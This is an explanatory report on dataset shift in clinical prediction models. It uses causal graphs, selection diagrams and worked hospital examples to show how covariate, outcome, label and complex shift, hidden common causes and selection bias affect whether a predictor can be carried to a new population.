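# Using causal graphs of covariate shift, outcome shift and selection bias to carry a predictor to a new population

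## Background: predictors, populations and causal graphs

A predictor takes facts about a person and returns the probability of an outcome, such as a complication after surgery or a missed loan payment. Developers fit it to records from one population, the source, but its users often apply it to another, the target, such as a second hospital, a later year, or a group of people whom the records barely cover. Machine-learning researchers use the term dataset shift when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between the two populations. A causal graph shows which variables cause which others. An analyst can mark on it the process responsible for the difference, and then work out which of the predictor's properties should still hold in the target.

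### A sepsis model at two hospitals

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with a hypothetical research group that builds a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is accurate at the hospital where it was built and does well in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the same data). At another hospital its accuracy drops and its predictions surprise the doctors. Investigators find that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they try a standard correction called importance weighting. They weight each training patient with inputs x in proportion to P_target(x) / P_source(x), which makes the training set resemble the new hospital's patients. Performance hardly improves, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for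 the same patient. The right remedy is to convert the readings to a common scale.

Weighting alters how often each reading occurs in the training data, but it cannot correct for the change here in what a reading implies about the patient. Amos Storkey described this kind of failure as domain shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Let x₀ be the patient's actual state, which nobody observes, and let x = f(x₀) be the reading, where f depends on the device. The risk given x₀ is the same at both hospitals, but the risk given x differs because the same x now comes from a different x₀.

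Real sepsis models also vary a good deal from place to place. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not; a coin flip scores 0.5.) Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three outside evaluations and got 0.65. Within one of those evaluations, nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the second version did better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. But the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another,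 even after fine-tuning on each site's past patients.

None of these figures identifies a cause. In the nine-hospital evaluation, the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions) had the two lowest AUROCs. The higher sepsis rates may explain this, but the hospitals may also have differed in equipment, record-keeping or prescribing, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input.

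### Why "the data differ" is too coarse

The difficulty is easier to see with a single input. Let X indicate whether a patient has a raised biomarker on admission, Y whether a complication follows within 30 days, and A whether the patient is at hospital a or hospital b. (The reasoning is the same if A stands for two subgroups of patients.) Suppose raised markers are more common at b, and that a raised marker goes with a lower risk there.

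Hospital b may have a more sensitive assay, which flags patients whom a would record as normal. Or more of b's patients may already take a drug, absent from the records, that raises the marker and protects against the complication. Or b may admit anyone with a raised marker, while a admits such people only if they also look ill. All three explanations can produce the same table of X against Y, but the first requires converting the readings, the second requires recording the drug, and the third requires finding out about the people whom a turned away.

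Butler and colleagues point out that P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, can change because a causal process changed, because a hidden common cause became more or less frequent, or because selection distorted the sample. These changes look the same statistically, so more data of the same kind will not show which one occurred. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) argue in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* that the probability distributions of two populations do not identify the mechanism that makes the populations differ. The mechanisms may differ even when the distributions are the same.

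### What a predictor estimates

Write Z for the inputs that a predictor uses, either X alone or X and A together, and R = f(Z) for the score it returns. For a yes-or-no outcome the ideal score is the true probability P(Y = 1 | Z), and a predictor that returns it is Bayes-optimal. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish two such ideals. The population-optimal predictor uses X only and returns P(Y = 1 | X). The subgroup-optimal predictor also uses A, and returns P(Y = 1 | X, A). An elementary identity connects them:

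P(Y=1 | X=x) = P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) · P(A=a | X=x) + P(Y=1 | X=x, A=b) · P(A=b | X=x)

For a patient with a raised marker, the population-optimal predictor returns an average of the two hospitals' risks, weighted by how many raised-marker patients come from each hospital. If the hospitals have the same risk at every value of X, the two predictors are the same. Otherwise, the average is too high for one hospital and too low for the other, and it changes whenever the mix of patients changes.

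A fitted model only approximates either ideal. The ideals are still worth studying, because their faults cannot come from a small sample or a poor fit.

A predictor is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of r, a fraction r have the outcome, that is, if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every r. (Calibrating a monitor, the remedy in the sepsis case, is unrelated.) Bayes-optimal predictors are calibrated in the population that defines them, but a calibrated predictor need not be Bayes-optimal. For example, a predictor that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. Scores that are calibrated over the whole population can also still be wrong within each group, as the averaging above shows.

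Two further properties, sufficiency and separation, concern A directly. Sufficiency holds when Y is independent of A given the score, written Y ⊥ A | R. The groups then share one calibration curve, so a doctor who sees a given score need not ask which hospital the patient came from. Sufficiency does not imply calibration, because the scores may be miscalibrated in the same way in both groups. Separation holds when the score is independent of A given the outcome, written R ⊥ A | Y. Scores then have the same distribution at a and at b among patients who go on to have the complication, and also among those who do not. Any alarm threshold therefore gives both groups the same rate of detected cases and the same rate of false alarms.

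### Graphs as sets of mechanisms

A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat such a graph as shorthand for a set of equations, one per variable. The graph X → Y stands for

X = f_X(U_X),  Y = f_Y(X, U_Y)

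where U_X and U_Y collect everything outside the model that affects X and Y. The analyst need not know the functions. Each equation is a mechanism: a process that fixes one variable from its direct causes and stays as it is unless something intervenes on it. Most of the content lies in the arrows that are missing. An arrow allows an influence of any strength, including a negligible one, whereas leaving it out is a claim that the influence does not exist.

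If the outside factors are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

For the graph age → X → Y, this gives P(age) · P(X | age) · P(Y | X). The rules of probability alone would give P(Y | X, age) as the last factor. Age drops out because the graph has no arrow from age to Y.

The split is useful because a change in one mechanism gives no reason to expect a change in the others. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume this and illustrate it with gene splicing, whose basic machinery may stay the same across species even though the genomes it works on differ. The assumption is plausible for a natural mechanism such as splicing, but less obviously safe for a hospital, where a manager may change the admission rules and the treatment protocol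 in the same week.

It also makes the direction of the arrow matter. Any joint distribution of X and Y can be written as P(X) · P(Y | X) or as P(Y) · P(X | Y), and the two products are numerically identical. Only one of them lists mechanisms. Suppose that the complication has already begun, undiagnosed, and is itself what raises the marker, so that Y → X. The mechanisms are then P(Y) and P(X | Y), and the quantity a predictor needs comes from Bayes' rule:

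P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

If the complication becomes more common, P(Y | X) generally changes too, even though the complication still affects the blood in the same way. With only two variables, independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, so the analyst must determine the direction from medical knowledge or add assumptions about the form of the noise.

Sometimes the outside factors are not independent, because two variables share a cause that nobody recorded. A bidirected edge, X ↔ Y, marks this. The drug that raises the marker and protects against the complication is such a cause. Call it U. Then

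P(X, Y) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(X | u) · P(Y | X, u)

and a change in P(u) alone, with both of the other mechanisms fixed, can alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) at once. To someone who sees only X and Y, it looks as though everything has changed. Pfohl and colleagues use bidirected edges for subgroup membership as well. They do not treat A as a direct cause of anybody's biomarker or complication. An edge A ↔ X instead means that some unrecorded influence on X is distributed differently across the groups.

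### Reading independence off a graph

The graph also determines which variables must be independent once others are known. The rule for finding these independences, d-separation, uses three patterns of arrows.

- A chain, age → X → Y. Older patients more often have a raised marker, and the marker leads to the complication; among patients with the same marker, age carries no further information about Y.
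- A fork, prescription ← neurodegeneration → biomarker. The dementia drug donepezil and a dementia biomarker go together in the records, but not among patients with the same degree of neurodegeneration.
- A collider, asthma → admission ← heart failure. The two diseases are independent in the general population and become associated among people in hospital.

The collider behaves in the opposite way to the other two, and it is the one that misleads people. In Butler and colleagues' hospital example, a patient admitted without severe asthma must have had some other reason to be there, and so tends to have worse heart failure. In a model trained on inpatients, asthma would therefore appear protective, even though it has no such effect in the patients' bodies.

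Longer paths are combinations of these patterns. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendant in C. If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given C in every distribution that the graph can generate. An open path allows dependence but does not guarantee it. The clause about descendants matters in practice because analysts can condition on a variable unintentionally. For example, a hospital has inpatient bills only for people it admitted, so anyone who analyses those bills is conditioning on admission.

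If X d-separates A from Y, then P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), and the population-optimal and subgroup-optimal predictors are the same function. This holds in the graph A ↔ X → Y, because the only path from A to Y runs through X as the middle of a chain. Adding an edge A ↔ Y opens a path that X cannot block, so knowing the hospital may then improve the prediction even for a patient whose marker is known.

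### Origins

In a 2009 chapter, Storkey matched each common type of dataset shift to its own causal model, credited the term covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, and warned that good performance in a stable setting is no evidence that a predictor will work well after a change. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished causal prediction, from cause to effect, from anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. They gave reading handwriting as an example of anticausal prediction, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the computer has to infer the intention from the image. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in a 2011 paper. These diagrams add nodes to a causal graph to mark the mechanisms that differ between two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim mainly wanted to carry the results of experiments from one population to another, but they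 extended the method to prediction and complained that machine-learning researchers rarely let causal knowledge guide the learning. Schölkopf and colleagues replied in 2012 that the diagrams were not general enough for their purposes, because a diagram expresses stability as conditional independence and so cannot show that a function has stayed the same while the noise around it has changed.

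## Drawing the graph of what differs between source and target

An analyst can draw most of a selection diagram before seeing any data from the target, because the diagram is based on knowledge of how the two places work. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the outcome to predict and the inputs that the predictor will have when it runs.
2. List the variables that help to produce the inputs and the outcome, including those that nobody recorded.
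3. Draw an arrow for each direct influence, and a bidirected edge wherever two variables share a cause that the list leaves out.
4. Ask of each variable whether the mechanism behind it could differ in the target.
5. Draw a square node D, the shift variable, with an arrow into every variable for which the answer is "yes" or "don't know".
6. Ask what a person's entry into the data depended on. If it depended on anything in the graph, draw a second square node S, the selection indicator, with arrows into it from those variables.

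The roadmap of Butler and colleagues covers the same material in the first two of its four stages. In the first, problem conceptualisation, clinicians and engineers choose the outcome and the inputs, name the environments in which the predictor will run, and consider whether to collect any variable missing from the data. The second stage, causal description, corresponds to steps 2 to 6. The third is a feasibility analysis, in which the developers check whether enough stable inputs remain and whether the model may update itself after deployment. In the fourth, they choose a deployment strategy. They may have to repeat stages, for instance if the stable inputs predict poorly.

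Step 4 is the hardest, and Butler and colleagues list things that vary in healthcare to help with it. Some differences are in the patients. When a family doctor uses a model built on hospital admissions, the patients may be at an earlier stage of disease. Others are in how patients are observed. One clinic weighs and measures its patients while another asks them for their height and weight, and two doctors may score the same patient differently on a coma scale. Definitions also change. The third international definition of sepsis replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, and COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A new definition requires an arrow from D into the recorded outcome, which is easy to overlook because no patient's body has changed.

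### The formal definition

Pearl and Bareinboim define a selection diagram for two populations that share a causal graph. Write fᵢ for the function that produces the variable Vᵢ in the source and P(Uᵢ) for the distribution of its outside factors, and write fᵢ* and P*(Uᵢ) for their counterparts in the target. The selection diagram keeps every arrow of the shared graph and adds

D → Vᵢ  whenever there might be a difference fᵢ ≠ fᵢ* or P(Uᵢ) ≠ P*(Uᵢ).

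Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call the set of variables with an arrow from D the domain discrepancy set, Δ. A variable outside Δ has the same function and the same distribution of outside factors in both populations. P(v | D = source) is the source distribution, and P(v | D = target) is the target distribution. The values of D are only labels, so they don't need probabilities. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a separate node for each mechanism that may differ. This report uses a single node with several arrows, as Jalaldoust and colleagues do.

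Because of the word "might" in this definition, an arrow from D means only that a mechanism may differ between the two populations, while a missing arrow means that it is exactly the same. A diagram with an unnecessary arrow covers a wider range of possible targets, and whatever holds across the wider range also holds across the narrower one. The extra arrow may therefore keep the analyst from reaching a valid conclusion, but it cannot produce a false one. Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the diagram can produce a false conclusion, which is why "don't know" counts as "yes" in step 5. But if every variable has an arrow from D, nothing can be learned about the target from the source.

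Jalaldoust and colleagues use an artificial example with two sources and one target to show how much a missing arrow can matter. Ten binary causes C determine Y, except that a hidden factor flips the result for 20% of people. W records that factor with some noise, and Z copies Y nine times out of ten and W otherwise. D has arrows into C and W but none into Y or Z. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

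| Classifier uses | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| C only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier fails because the noise in W amounts to a coin flip in the target. The third does well, even though Z is an effect of Y, because there is no arrow from D to Z. If the mechanism of Z could have changed in the target, the third classifier's error rates of 3% and 5% in the sources would have been no more reassuring than the first's 1% and 4%.

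The arrows also don't show how large a change is or whether its form is known. In recordings of electrical activity in the brain, for example, the reference voltage drifts and adds roughly the same offset to all the readings from one region. Butler and colleagues point out that technicians can remove most of this offset by comparing neighbouring electrodes. The graph would show only an arrow from D into the readings, so it helps to note beside each arrow whatever else is known about the change.

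### Two worked cases

The first case from Butler and colleagues concerns a model that looks at photographs of skin lesions and predicts whether a biopsy will find melanoma. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, and the ink appears in the photograph. The disease itself is unrecorded. The graph has these arrows:

- disease → biopsy result
- disease → appearance of the skin → photograph
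- appearance of the skin → ink markings → photograph
- D → ink markings

The last arrow is there because some doctors and institutions mark lesions more readily than others. Within one hospital, ink is a good sign of melanoma because dermatologists mark the lesions they suspect, and a model can learn to look for it. At a hospital with different marking habits, the same ink means something else. No arrow from D enters the path from the disease through the skin to the photograph, and the developers hope to use this path.

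Some of the missing arrows may be needed, though. Butler and colleagues mention that sites also differ in how they acquire images, which would require an arrow from D directly into the photograph. They add that the site may be associated with the biopsy result because referral and biopsy practices differ. It would be better to draw these two practices separately. Referral affects which patients arrive, so it requires an arrow from D into the disease. The decision to take a biopsy determines which lesions have a result at all, so it should be modeled through S.

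In their second case, the developers want to predict whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. They have a blood or spinal-fluid biomarker, p-tau217, and a record of whether the patient takes donepezil. Unobserved neurodegeneration influences the biomarker, the prescription and the later dementia. D has one arrow, into the prescription, because clinics have different prescribing policies. A conservative clinic prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there learns to treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is close. At a clinic that prescribes at the first signs, that model would predict severe dementia far too often. Butler and colleagues conclude that the biomarker is the stable input and that the safest model uses it alone. They would keep the prescription as an input if tests showed that the loss of accuracy was small, or if data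 from the new clinic allowed a correction.

This conclusion assumes that no arrow runs from D to the biomarker. If the two clinics use different assays, the graph needs that arrow, and the biomarker has the same problem as the monitor readings in the sepsis example. Donepezil treats symptoms, so if doctors judge severity by symptoms, the graph may also need an arrow from the prescription to the outcome. A change in prescribing policy would then alter the outcome as well as the input. The training data might also come from a research cohort such as the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, whose volunteers may not resemble the patients of an ordinary clinic. Step 6 would then be to record what influenced who joined the cohort.

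### Two kinds of square node

The two square nodes are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the letter S for both. In Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams, S is a shift variable with arrows out of it, whereas Pfohl and colleagues use S for selection and draw arrows into it. Butler and colleagues use S for a shift variable when they introduce their notation, and also for the appearance of the skin in the melanoma case, the prescribing policy in the dementia case, and admission to hospital in a third case. The direction of the arrows is a safer guide than the letter. Pearl and Bareinboim noted in a 2011 footnote that the arrows point towards the node when it represents the selection of people into a study.

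An arrow out of D means that a mechanism may work differently in the other population. An arrow into S means that the mechanisms are the same but that some people are missing from the data, and that their absence had to do with the variable at the arrow's tail. Both can be added to the graph age → X → Y, where X is again a raised biomarker and Y a complication. With D → X, the source data follow

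P_source(age, X, Y) = P(age) · P_source(X | age) · P(Y | X)

and with X → S they follow

P(age, X, Y | S = 1) = P(age) · P(X | age) · P(Y | X) · P(S = 1 | X) / P(S = 1).

Suppose that half the people in the target are over 65, and that 70% of the older people and 30% of the younger people have a raised marker. In the source data, 80% of people have a raised marker. Something in the local diet may raise it, so that 90% of older people and 70% of younger people there have a raised marker. Alternatively, the source could be a hospital in the target region that admits everyone with a raised marker and a quarter of everyone else.

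| | Target | Source if D → X | Source if X → S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised marker | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Over 65 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Risk of Y at each value of X | same | same | same |

The admission rule, unlike the diet, changes the age distribution, because selecting people by their marker also selects for anything that makes a raised marker more likely. In this example, the risk at each value of X stays the same in both cases, but it would generally change if admission also depended on the complication.

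One graph can contain both a shift node D and a selection node S. In the third case of Butler and colleagues, which concerns readmission for heart failure, S is hospital admission. Asthma, heart failure and the hospital's admission policy all have arrows into S. The policy is a shift variable because a specialised hospital admits only the sickest patients, while a community hospital admits more widely. The graph therefore includes D → S, which means that the selection filter differs between hospitals.

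Subgroup membership A doesn't need a third kind of node. Whether A stands for sex or ethnicity within one dataset or for the hospital a patient attends, the analyst asks which mechanisms differ between its values. Pfohl and colleagues draw A ↔ X where an analyst comparing two hospitals would draw D → X, but both graphs give the same answer about whether Y depends on A or D once X is known. In practice, a predictor can use A as an input because A is a column in the training data with every value present, whereas the training data has no rows for a new hospital.

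### The direction of the arrow and the grain of X

The analyst also has to decide whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and the order of events often helps. Butler and colleagues note that predicting a cause from its effects is possible in diagnosis but not in prognosis. A disease that is already present can have caused today's test result, but a complication that begins next month cannot. Ruling out one direction does not establish the other, because X and Y may share a cause. The dementia model is prognostic, but it can work even if the biomarker does not cause severe dementia, since both follow from neurodegeneration. In the melanoma graph, the photograph and the biopsy result are likewise both effects of the disease.

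Medical practice tends to skip this decision. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) observes that for some markers the arrow runs from the disease to the test result. A clinic that adopts such a marker "as is" assumes that the risk at each test value stays the same. The paper argues that this is generally reasonable only if the marker captures the causes of every difference in how common the outcome is. That is a strong assumption, and drawing the graph at least makes it visible, because the analyst has to leave out the arrow from D into the disease.

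How finely to divide X depends partly on effort. Pfohl and colleagues keep all the covariates in one node, which suits general results about types of shift but can hide important differences between the inputs of a particular predictor. If the dementia model's two inputs shared one node, the arrow from D would mark both as suspect, and the analyst could not see that the biomarker might be safe. A single node can also mix causes with effects. In a lung cancer example from Butler and colleagues, smoking raises the risk of the disease, and the disease causes weight loss. If smoking and weight loss shared one node X, neither X → Y nor Y → X would be right.

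On the other hand, every additional variable brings more arrows to justify. Going from five variables to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. Some inputs, such as images, also can't be usefully divided, because nobody can say which mechanism produces a single pixel. In the melanoma case, the solution was to keep the photograph as one variable and divide its causes into the ink and the appearance of the skin.

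### How drawings go wrong

The most damaging omission from the graph is probably a hidden common cause, such as the unrecorded drug that raises the marker and protects against the complication. Suppose the marker is raised in 80% of people on the drug and 20% of those off it. Among people with a raised marker, the risk of the complication is 10% on the drug and 30% off it. If 10% of people in the source take the drug, a patient with a raised marker has a risk of about 24%. If half the people in the target take it, the risk is 14%, even though the drug, the marker and the complication are related as before. An analyst who drew only D → X → Y would expect the risk to stay at 24%.

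To fix the graph, one can either add the drug as an unrecorded variable with an arrow from D or mark every variable the drug affects. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) takes the second approach. In its example, diet and physical activity influence both blood pressure and the use of a diabetes drug, and these habits differ between Houston and Boston, so blood pressure and drug use each get an arrow. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) has a similar structure outside medicine, with several panels of people answering moral questions. People with the same values give the same answer to a given question on every panel, but the panels have different mixes of values, and each question tends to reach people whose values fit the mix. The relation between question and answer therefore varies by panel.

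Where D enters can matter a great deal for one purpose and little for another. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a study in Los Angeles that records people's language skill but not their age. Age affects the outcome, and skill is merely a sign of age. Skill has a different distribution in New York, either because New Yorkers are older (D → age) or because they learn sooner (D → skill), and nobody can find out which from the recorded variables. If they learn sooner, the average effect of a treatment carries over to New York unchanged. If they are older, it may not. Someone who wanted to predict the outcome from skill would be in trouble in both cases. The risk in New York at a given level of skill is

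P_target(Y | skill) = Σ_age P(Y | age) · P_target(age | skill)

and the last factor generally changes whether it is age or learning that differs.

Leaving out one arrow from D is a smaller mistake, but even a careful drawing can contain it. In the lung cancer example, Butler and colleagues suppose that a health service widens its screening programme, so doctors find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. Butler and colleagues draw a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. But the outcome they want to predict is a lung cancer diagnosis, and the policy affects weight loss at diagnosis by changing who receives a diagnosis and when. A more cautious drawing would add a second arrow, from the policy to the diagnosis. Without it, an analyst might discard weight loss and trust a model based on smoking and age, even though the new programme could also make that model's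 predictions less accurate.

Often nobody knows enough to settle on one graph. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may know only a few of the arrows and some of the shifted variables. It therefore works with a collection of candidate invariances, which has one member when the graph and the shifted variables are both known, and more otherwise. An analyst can do something similar by drawing the two or three graphs that colleagues would defend and keeping the conclusions that hold in every graph.

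The formal definition also assumes that both populations have the same variables and the same arrows, though the arrows can differ in some cases. Pearl and Bareinboim let D switch off an arrow in one population, so the diagram can include an influence that exists only in the other. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) likewise allows either population to lack some arrows, as long as the combined diagram has no cycle. The no-cycle condition rules out a pair of hospitals where an abnormal test leads to a prescription in one and the prescription leads to the test in the other.

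The problem is harder when source and target record different variables. If one clinic measures weight and the other asks patients for it, the analyst can add true weight as an unrecorded node, with arrows from true weight and D into recorded weight. This doesn't help when one hospital stores hourly readings and the other only a daily summary. The theory of causal abstraction studies maps between causal models with different levels of detail. These maps can merge several variables into one or split one into several. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to transport between populations in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, but they make the standard assumption that source and target share their variables and graph, so hospitals with mismatched records can't yet use their method. The method also needs the true graph, or a good estimate of it, and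 works only for linear models.

Finally, some changes can't be drawn as a single arrow. Butler and colleagues list clinical protocols, workflows, policy targets, resource allocation and professional norms, and concede that these may be hard to represent formally. They recommend studying a hospital's organisation alongside the graph. A prescribing rule is easy to draw, as the dementia case shows. But a new waiting-time target might affect which patients are tested, how soon a doctor sees them, what staff write down and who is sent home, all at once. An accurate graph of that change would have an arrow from D into nearly every variable, and the developers would then need data from the target population.

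## Identifying covariate, outcome and complex shift

An analyst with data from both populations, or from several subgroups, can check which parts of the joint distribution of the covariates X and the outcome Y differ between them. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish six cases, using graphs of X, Y and group membership A.

| Shift | Graph | Differs between groups | Same in every group | Independence |
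|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A ↔ X → Y | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) | Y ⊥ A ∣ X |
| Outcome shift | X → Y ↔ A | P(Y ∣ X) | P(X) | X ⊥ A |
| Complex shift, X causes Y | A ↔ X → Y ↔ A | P(X) and P(Y ∣ X) | neither | none |
| Label shift | A ↔ Y → X | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) | X ⊥ A ∣ Y |
| Presentation shift | Y → X ↔ A | P(X ∣ Y) | P(Y) | Y ⊥ A |
| Complex shift, Y causes X | A ↔ Y → X ↔ A | P(Y) and P(X ∣ Y) | neither | none |

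The table lists only the mechanisms, and other distributions usually change as a result. Under covariate shift, for example, P(Y) generally differs between the groups because high-risk values of X are more common in one of them.

Covariate, outcome, label and presentation shift each leave exactly one independence among X, Y and A. Under covariate shift, conditioning on X blocks the only path from A to Y, so A and Y are independent given X. Under outcome shift, the only path from X to A passes through Y, which is a collider, so X and A are independent unless we condition on Y. Swapping X and Y in these two graphs gives label shift and presentation shift, respectively. In both complex shifts, every pair of variables shares an edge, so no independence remains.

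Only covariate shift keeps P(Y | X) the same in every group. Label shift changes it through Bayes' rule, so the risk at every marker value is higher in groups where the complication is more common.

Terminology varies between authors. Butler and colleagues call outcome shift "concept shift" and presentation shift "anti-causal features shift". Some authors say "covariate shift" whenever the mechanism behind X changes, whether or not other mechanisms change too, so it is worth checking a paper's definition before relying on its results.

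### Why no arrow leaves A

Pfohl and colleagues connect A to X and Y only with bidirected edges. Suppose one ethnic group has more complications at the same marker value because more of its members live near busy roads. An arrow A → Y would mean that ethnicity itself causes complications. With A ↔ Y, the difference comes from an unrecorded influence, here air pollution. In their simulation of covariate shift, a hidden variable U sets the average value of X, and A is a copy of U. The groups therefore differ in X even though A has no causal effect on any variable.

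In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) instead draw arrows from age and sex to a patient's skin condition and to the photograph of it. This makes sense for age, which affects the skin. It would also make sense if A were a hospital whose staff treat the patients.

With only three variables, replacing A ↔ X by A → X changes none of the independences in the table, so testing them cannot distinguish the two graphs. The choice may still affect what the analyst does next, because a bidirected edge represents an unmeasured common cause that someone could measure. If the hospitals recorded exposure to air pollution and it accounted for the whole difference, Y would be independent of A given X and pollution, so one predictor could serve both groups.

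### The example in numbers

From here on, the two-hospital example uses fixed numbers. X = 1 means a raised marker, and Y = 1 means a complication within 30 days. The top three rows of the table define each shift, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Covariate: a | Covariate: b | Outcome: a | Outcome: b | Complex: a | Complex: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a raised marker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
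| Risk if X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Risk if X = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share with the complication | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Raised marker, among Y = 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Raised marker, among Y = 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Under complex shift, for instance, the share of patients at b with the complication is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56.

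In the covariate-shift columns, patients with the same marker value have the same risk whichever hospital they attend. Yet hospital b has twice as many complications as a, and 90% of its complication patients had a raised marker, against 60% at a. Someone who saw only these figures might wrongly suspect that b gives worse care or has a different assay.

### One pattern, several causes

In the outcome-shift columns, the risk is higher at b for both marker values, perhaps because a mechanism differs. For example, staff at b may respond more slowly to early signs of trouble, so more patients develop the complication.

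But the mechanism could also be the same at both hospitals, with frailer patients at b. Suppose that neither hospital records frailty, and that frailty is unrelated to the marker and affects the risk as follows.

| | Not frail | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Risk if X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If a quarter of the patients at a are frail and three quarters of those at b, the risks with a raised marker are

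a: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.6
b: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.8

and the same calculation without a raised marker gives 0.1 and 0.2. These are exactly the figures for outcome shift, yet two patients with the same marker value and the same frailty have the same risk at either hospital.

Selection can produce much the same pattern. Suppose the two hospitals have identical patients, 40% of whom have a raised marker. The risk of the complication is 0.6 for those patients and 0.1 for the rest. Hospital b records outcomes only for patients who come back, which includes everyone with the complication but only 40% of the others. In b's records, the risks are then 0.79 and 0.22, and the share of patients with a raised marker is 52%. Because both the risks and the share have changed, this looks like complex shift. If the chance of coming back also depended on the marker, the records could look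 exactly like outcome shift.

Refitting the predictor on b's outcomes would deal with the slow response and help with frailty, although recording frailty would improve the predictions at both hospitals. In the selection case, refitting would make the predictor worse because b's records overstate the risk.

The direction of causation creates a further ambiguity. Suppose that the complication raises the marker, and that at both hospitals 60% of patients with the complication and 10% of those without it have a raised marker. If 20% of patients at hospital a have the complication, its figures are the same as in the covariate-shift column. If 40% have it at hospital b, 30% of b's patients have a raised marker, and Bayes' rule gives a risk of 0.80 for them and 0.23 for the others. An analyst who assumed that X causes Y would see both P(X) and P(Y | X) change and would diagnose complex shift, with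 two mechanisms to repair, although the hospitals differ only in how common the complication is.

Covariate shift can also arise in several ways, as Butler and colleagues illustrate. For example, hospital b might admit patients according to their marker. P(X) then differs between the hospitals but P(Y | X) does not, whether the marker causes the complication or vice versa.

In the example above, frailty was unrelated to the marker. But Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden causes usually affect both X and Y, like the unrecorded drug described earlier. P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can then all change together, and the only stable distribution is that of X and Y given the hidden cause, which nobody observes.

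In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X in every environment, but the hidden cause has a different average in each one, and a linear regression fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Several methods designed to cope with distribution shift made the same mistake. The regression recovered the upward slope when summary statistics of X from each environment were added as inputs.

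### Testing which shift occurred

Each independence in the table of shifts corresponds to a comparison between the hospitals:

- X ⊥ A: the same share of patients has a raised marker at both.
- Y ⊥ A: the same share has the complication.
- Y ⊥ A | X: patients with a raised marker have the same risk at both, and so do patients without one.
- X ⊥ A | Y: a raised marker is equally common at both among patients with the complication, and also among those without it.

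If exactly one of these holds, it points to the corresponding simple shift. If none holds, the shift is complex or a hidden common cause of X and Y has changed. If all four hold, the data show no shift. *CausalShift* (2026) describes DetectShift, a toolkit by Maia Polo and colleagues that combines tests of these four distributions with a test of the joint distribution of X and Y.

With a yes-or-no marker, an ordinary comparison of two proportions is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between risks of 0.1 and 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about 200 patients without a raised marker from each hospital. For the same chance of detecting the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, the analyst needs about 80 patients with a raised marker from each.

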